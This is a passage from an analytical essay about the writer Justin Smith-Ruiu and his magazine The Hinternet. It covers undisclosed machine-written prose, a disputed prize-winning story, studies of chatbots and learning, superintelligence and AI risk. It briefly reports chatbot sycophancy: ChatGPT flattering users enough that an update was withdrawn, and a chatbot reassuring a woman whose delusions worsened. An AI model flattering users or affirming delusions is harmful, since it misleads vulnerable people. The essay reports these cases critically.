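Machine writing also raises a question of fairness to readers. The programmer Brandur Leach (2026) asks what difference it makes, once a text exists, whether a person or an LLM produced it, and admits that he has no worked-out answer. He still certifies that no prose on his site comes from an LLM, though he uses LLMs for code and proofreading. He won't save his own time by generating words that he expects other people to spend time reading. A reader who enjoys a text hasn't wasted any time, as Smith-Robot could answer, but readers can't know whether they will enjoy it until they have spent time on it, and the author's effort used to be some sign that it would be worth reading.

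Undisclosed machine text affects reading in general, and even someone who cares only about effects should count that. In *Don't Let LLMs Write For You*, Justis Mills (2026) says that he stops reading when he suspects AI prose, much sooner than he would over typos. The journalist Jason Koebler, whose essay Willison (2026) recommends, finds constantly filtering for AI text exhausting and believes that AI is starting to distort how people write.

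The Hinternet defends itself mostly by saying that it has told readers about the practice many times and calls itself a fictional publication. That seems a fair defence for regular subscribers, since they have agreed to the game and we don't accuse novelists of lying. But a general disclosure doesn't tell anyone which text came from a program, and people who follow a link to one essay may never see the masthead. A note at the end of each piece, saying whether any of it came from a program, would still let readers guess until they had finished, and would be only a small burden on the magazine.

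### "The Serpent in the Grove"

In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", about a man who tries and fails to kill his wife. According to Compact's *The AI Serpent in the Literary Grove*, the judge who chose it, Sharma Taylor, called its language "sublime". Other readers thought the language showed that AI had written it. Pangram's *AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction* reports that on 18 May the writer Nabeel Qureshi announced that ChatGPT had won a literary prize, citing phrases of the form "Not X, not Y, but Z". Someone then ran the story through Pangram's detector, which classed it as entirely AI-generated, though Pangram sells the detector and so has an interest in the result.

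Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that AI detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English. The charge of bias rests on Stanford research from 2023 on essays by non-native speakers. That research didn't test Pangram, so it justifies caution but doesn't prove that Pangram was wrong here. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, examined the regional winners' drafts, notes, outlines and timestamped documents and concluded that none of them had used AI (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). The foundation had its own reasons to want a clean winner, but this is better evidence than a detector's estimate from the finished text, because drafts record how someone wrote a story. Nazir says he never used AI and opposes those who do (Arts Lounge NYC, *Creativity Versus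 Technology*, 2026). He won the overall prize from 7,806 entries. The magazine Granta, which had published the winners since 2012, ended the partnership.

Nazir would have been spared all this if people had followed Smith-Robot's principle. If Taylor was right that the imagery is vivid, it stays vivid whatever a detector reports. Yet the foundation checked who had written the story, rather than defending its winner by saying that origin was irrelevant. That seems right for a prize, because a prize pays a writer for an achievement and thousands of others have competed for it. A magazine's readers aren't awarding anything, so they are freer to judge a story by its effect. Even so, people who suspected a program took the sentences that Taylor admired as signs of one. Some of that may be prejudice, but it suggests that few of us can read a text without forming some idea of who wrote it.

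The accusation was plausible because machine text is known to circulate under human names. An editor who adds to it, however playfully, makes readers a little less likely to believe an honest writer. The same thing happened again in the autumn. After an article in The Atlantic, the trustees of the Caine Prize for African Writing spent a month reviewing "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, and confirmed in November that the award stands (Caine Prize's *Press*). Bartlett (2026) reports in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* that the case has raised questions about racial bias and about who gets to define human writing.

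### Whose opinion is it?

It would be a mistake to quote Smith-Robot as if he were Smith-Ruiu. The robot speaks for the magazine as "we", and what he says about its tricks fits what Smith-Ruiu is known to do, so the admission is probably true. His argument that origins don't count is harder to attribute to Smith-Ruiu. Smith-Robot is the character in "Bun" who wanted to replace his author, and a robot has an obvious interest in persuading people of this. The safest reading is that Smith-Ruiu thought the argument worth publishing.

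Readers also can't tell from Smith-Ruiu's byline whether a text is fact or fiction. In *An Introduction to Philology*, Smith-Ruiu (2024) writes as a future scholar studying the scraps of the internet that survived a solar flare. The Hinternet's Editorial Board introduced *The Replacement Agency* (2025) as a text he had forwarded without comment, which "might or might not be intended as a short story". Even the overview that The Hinternet offered new subscribers in 2026 opens with a mock debate about whether the magazine dates from the Renaissance. La Torre reports that Smith-Ruiu claims Mark Twain as an ancestor because Twain refused to say when he was making things up.

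The way a piece argues is a better guide to whether Smith-Ruiu means it than the name it is signed with. In his essays on AGI, he set out an argument, answered objections and gave ground on one of them, as people usually do when they mean what they say. His plainest remark on machine writing in his own name is much gloomier than Smith-Robot's forecast. La Torre quotes him describing the danger behind "Bun" as "the existential threat to writing as a creative endeavor", which agrees with his 2019 comparison of writers to weavers. He may have changed his mind by the end of 2025, or "Beyond Interpassivity" may be a late instalment of the same story, in which the robot finally gets the byline and tells readers not to worry.

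## What does he think AI does to human minds, and what does he fear from it?

Smith-Ruiu is much more hopeful about learning with machines than about writing with them. Writing under his own name in the free opening of *AI Is Making Us Smarter* (Smith-Ruiu, 2025), dated 29 June, he compares himself to a library janitor in an episode of the television series *Amazing Stories* who absorbs the contents of the shelves around him until his brain gives out. He believes we are in the middle of the most significant cognitive revolution in the history of our species.

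### Learning that stays in the head

Smith-Ruiu distinguishes facts people can look up from learning they absorb. Anyone with a phone can find almost any fact within about five seconds, and so "knows" it in a loose sense. He calls this prosthetic knowledge, and it is much of what he valued in Wikipedia in 2022. Absorbed learning stays in a person's head and connects with everything else the person understands. For example, someone who has understood why a war ended can use that when reading about another war, whereas a treaty date they looked up is soon forgotten. He says AI now expands absorbed learning too.

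If he is right, AI has reversed a loss that he was still mourning two years earlier. In *Do technological innovations yield net gains in the long run?* (2023), an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he recalled Frances Yates's book *The Art of Memory*, about medieval scholars who built elaborate structures in their minds to hold whole bodies of learning. They gave up the practice once they could keep that learning on a shelf. Now, he said, we don't even bother with the shelf, because Wikipedia is always at hand. He thought we should see the loss of such an inner skill somewhat as we see the extinction of a species or the death of a language.

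His evidence for the change is two files containing well over 500 pages of his exchanges with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, all from the previous month. The files are for paying subscribers, and he offers them only as a "partial demonstration". Transcripts can show what he asked and how closely he followed the answers, but not how much he still knew weeks later. To test that, somebody would have to question him without a chatbot and compare him with a similar scholar who had spent the same hours in a library.

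### What experiments have found

Researchers have run roughly this kind of test on other people. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning", a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some students practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, some with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that teachers had set up to give hints and withhold answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent.

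Then everyone took an exam without help. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those without a chatbot, so their much better practice scores didn't measurably carry over to the exam. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better. Smith-Ruiu writes that he "cannot shake the feeling" that people are coming to share in a superintelligence. That feeling may be unreliable, as the Turkish students' sense of what they had learned was.

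"Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, had more press coverage but is weaker evidence. Fifty-four adults wrote short essays over three sessions while caps recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the rest had no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, but that may only mean their task was easier. It is more telling that most of the ChatGPT group hadn't absorbed their own essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 couldn't quote correctly from what they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

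Some evidence also supports Smith-Ruiu. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, each of whom learned one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor. The typical gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the students spent less time on the lesson. The tutor worked from step-by-step solutions that the instructors had written, so the trial shows that a carefully prepared chatbot can teach very well. It doesn't show how much the students remembered later, because they took the test straight after the lesson.

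Smith-Ruiu uses AI somewhat differently from all these people. He chooses his own subjects, has no essay to hand in, and apparently keeps asking questions because he wants to understand. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's "How AI Impacts Skill Formation" (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, comes closer to his case. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Within the AI group, though, people who asked for explanations did far better than people who let the assistant write the code. The researchers didn't assign anyone to ask questions, so the questioners may have been better learners already. Still, the pattern fits the Turkish experiment, where the harm came from a chatbot that handed over answers.

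His subtitle is "Or Is It Just Me?", and the studies suggest that the benefit is limited to him and people who use chatbots as he does. His prior knowledge helps him as well as his motivation. When ChatGPT gave him Turkish phrases as Karakalpak, he noticed because he already knew enough about Turkic languages. A beginner with the same curiosity would have learned the mistake, and errors people have learned do more harm than errors in a book no one has read. I find it easy to believe that chatbots have made a well-read professor better read, but a revolution for the whole species would require the same to happen to people who mostly want to finish their homework.

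### When the feeling goes wrong

A chatbot can also make its users feel cleverer by agreeing with them. In April 2025, two months before the essay, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people too much. For most users the result is a little vanity, but some have fared much worse. "AI psychosis", a popular term and not a clinical diagnosis, refers to cases in which people develop delusions, or existing delusions get worse, in connection with chatbot use, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*

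Doctors still don't know how often a chatbot causes the illness and how often it worsens an existing one. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) report a case in which the illness seems to have been new. A young woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant, so the chatbot may have been one cause among several.

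The Hinternet published *AI Psychosis!* in late 2025. Only paying subscribers can read its argument, and the free opening is an appeal to subscribe. It is unclear from the title whether the piece is a warning or a joke, because the magazine has also published a comic story about a man merging with ChatGPT.

### Who becomes superintelligent?

Smith-Ruiu thinks the idea of machine superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human being, makes no sense if we consider the machine apart from the people who use it. He disagrees by name with Nick Bostrom, who made the idea widely known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and with Mark Zuckerberg, who by the summer of 2025 was hiring researchers to build such a machine at Meta. "We are the ones who are becoming superintelligent", Smith-Ruiu writes, and he thinks the usual term misnames something real that is happening to us.

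He asserts this in the free opening without arguing for it, but his earlier work suggests a reason. In 2022 he held that programs are intelligent only in a metaphorical sense. If so, what they produce becomes knowledge only when a person understands it, and a superintelligent machine without people could produce an enormous amount of material but no knowledge.

Chess is a difficult case for Smith-Ruiu. In the late 1990s Garry Kasparov promoted chess played by teams of a person and a computer, and for some years such teams could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become far better than any person, and a human partner now adds little. Smith-Ruiu could reply that winning at chess isn't intelligence unless somebody cares about the game, but that is a dispute about a word. We would have reason to fear a machine that could plan a war better than any general, whether or not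 we called it intelligent.

The other half of his claim also misuses the word "superintelligent", which ordinarily means beyond what any human being can do. Someone who learns faster with a chatbot becomes better informed, perhaps much better informed. Five hundred pages of conversation in a month is impressive, but a seventeenth-century scholar with a good library would have recognised that kind of achievement.

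### What he fears

Smith-Ruiu's worries about technology start from a view of history. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that human life has on the whole become neither better nor worse, because new inventions create the needs they then satisfy. Cars got people to work faster, so people moved further from work, and many now spend years of their lives in traffic. The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that technology also meets needs people had all along, such as saving a daughter from disease. The objection seems plainly right, and Smith-Ruiu didn't really answer it, because he replied that innovation always involves trade-offs, which Greenberg had never denied.

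He is more convincing about taste. As a young man he found unrelated records in the bargain bins of used record shops, whereas Spotify offers him songs that resemble the last one. He asked what an algorithm would recommend to somebody who had just watched *Empire*, Andy Warhol's eight-hour film of the Empire State Building, and supposed it would be a twelve-hour film of the Chrysler Building. Following Kant, he thinks artistic genius consists in a move that no rule could have produced, so a system that works by finding similarities will keep missing it.

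Greenberg pointed out that many recommendation systems ignore what a film is like. They find people who enjoyed the same things as you and suggest what else those people enjoyed, which might serve an admirer of Warhol quite well. Smith-Ruiu agreed that this was very different and changed his complaint, saying that soon there may be nobody left with such tastes to match. He acknowledged that he was now worrying more about the culture than the software. He told Greenberg that algorithms are neither good nor bad in themselves, and that the chief evil is that companies can use them only to maximise profit.

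This also explains why he was only partly gloomy about AI art. He expected people who only consume art to have a bleak century. But he follows the German poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller in thinking that making art matters more than consuming it, and he called the present a golden age for spreading artistic creativity. He thought people could decide for themselves whether to use an image generator or construction paper.

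In the spring of 2025 he wrote about the future of the humanities. He blamed their collapse mainly on governments, administrators and empty paperwork, and expected technology to help rescue them. In the free opening of *Can the Humanities Survive?* (Smith-Ruiu, 2025), he recalls that in 1660 anyone who wanted to see a dolphin dissected was better off going to a coffee house than to a university. Global trade and the printing press had helped to draw intellectual life out of the old institutions. He expects the humanities likewise to survive outside them, online, until people build new ones. The Hinternet overview of 2026 advertises one attempt to build such an institution, a course from the magazine's foundation on the origins of the American "Military-Information-Technology Complex". Participants in the course write a book together.

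Two weeks later, in the free opening of *Creative Humanities* (Smith-Ruiu, 2025), he describes the emails he gets from young people in Egypt, Nigeria and India. Many come from small, traditional communities, and machine translation increasingly lets them read him and write to him. He thinks billions of others in similar conditions will learn to love Plato online or not at all. The emails are better evidence than his transcripts that the technology can widen other people's minds, although people who write to a philosopher are not a random sample.

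On the same page he says we can be certain of a near future with weakened institutions, "machine domination" and governments that don't care whether people flourish. He doesn't explain there what he means by machine domination. He probably meant what he had complained about in 2022, that people deform their lives to suit algorithms. He was probably not predicting that a superior intelligence would seize power, because he had called AGI impossible three weeks before making this prediction.

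### Catastrophe, alignment and regulation

Smith-Ruiu made his most direct statement about catastrophic risk from AI in a conversation on Clearer Thinking, where he compared AI to nuclear physics. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that research on uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs. Smith-Ruiu suggested that perhaps any science, not just physics, ends up with a technology that could destroy the world once it gains enough control over its object, and that information science may now be reaching that point. He said "perhaps" several times and stressed that he wasn't being definitive.

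The comparison gives a reason to be alert, but a much weaker one than Einstein had. Einstein's letter described a mechanism that other physicists could check, a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium. Smith-Ruiu proposed no way for AI to destroy anything. He does take such dangers seriously in general. In one of his thought experiments, he said he would probably choose to be born in the year 1000 rather than in the twenty-first century, because living under nuclear weapons is like spending your whole life with a gun pointed at you.

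He doesn't appear to have written at any length about catastrophic risk from AI, alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) or how governments should regulate AI. None of these subjects appears in the titles that The Hinternet (2025) lists for that year up to early December, though an essay can discuss something its title leaves out. The omission fits his interests, since he said in 2022 that he had no policy solutions for social media, and he has little reason to write about controlling machine superintelligence if he finds the idea incoherent. But alignment is also a problem for existing systems, because a chatbot that encourages a delusion is doing something its makers didn't want, whether or not it thinks.

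### A prize for perpetual peace

The magazine has come closest to a practical question about technology in an essay contest. The Editorial Board announced it in The Hinternet's *Digital Plowshares* (2025) on 21 March 2025, two days before "'AGI' Is Impossible" appeared. The editors admitted to misgivings but said they were still "children of the Enlightenment". Entrants were to explain how current and emerging technologies might best help to secure perpetual peace, for a $10,000 prize from a benefactor. Few people seemed to notice. In a reminder, The Hinternet (2025) begged readers to spread the word and wondered whether its many jokes had left them unable to tell when it was serious.

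In its rules, the Hinternet acknowledged that technology and war have advanced together, and asked for proposals that would avoid "excessive compromises to human freedom". That condition matters because the most obvious technical route to peace is to watch everyone all the time, which Smith-Ruiu considers the worst future of all. The question is still surprisingly optimistic, because the Hinternet asked only how technology could bring peace, as Leibniz had hoped it would. The Academy of Dijon had asked whether progress had done any good, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the most famous winner of an Enlightenment essay contest, took its prize in 1750 by arguing that the progress of the sciences and arts had corrupted morals.

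Carlyn Zwarenstein (2025), a science journalist in Toronto who wrote *On Opium*, a book about pain and pleasure, won the contest. Her essay, which takes the contest's question as its title, appeared on 2 December 2025, but only the magazine's paying subscribers can read her answer.
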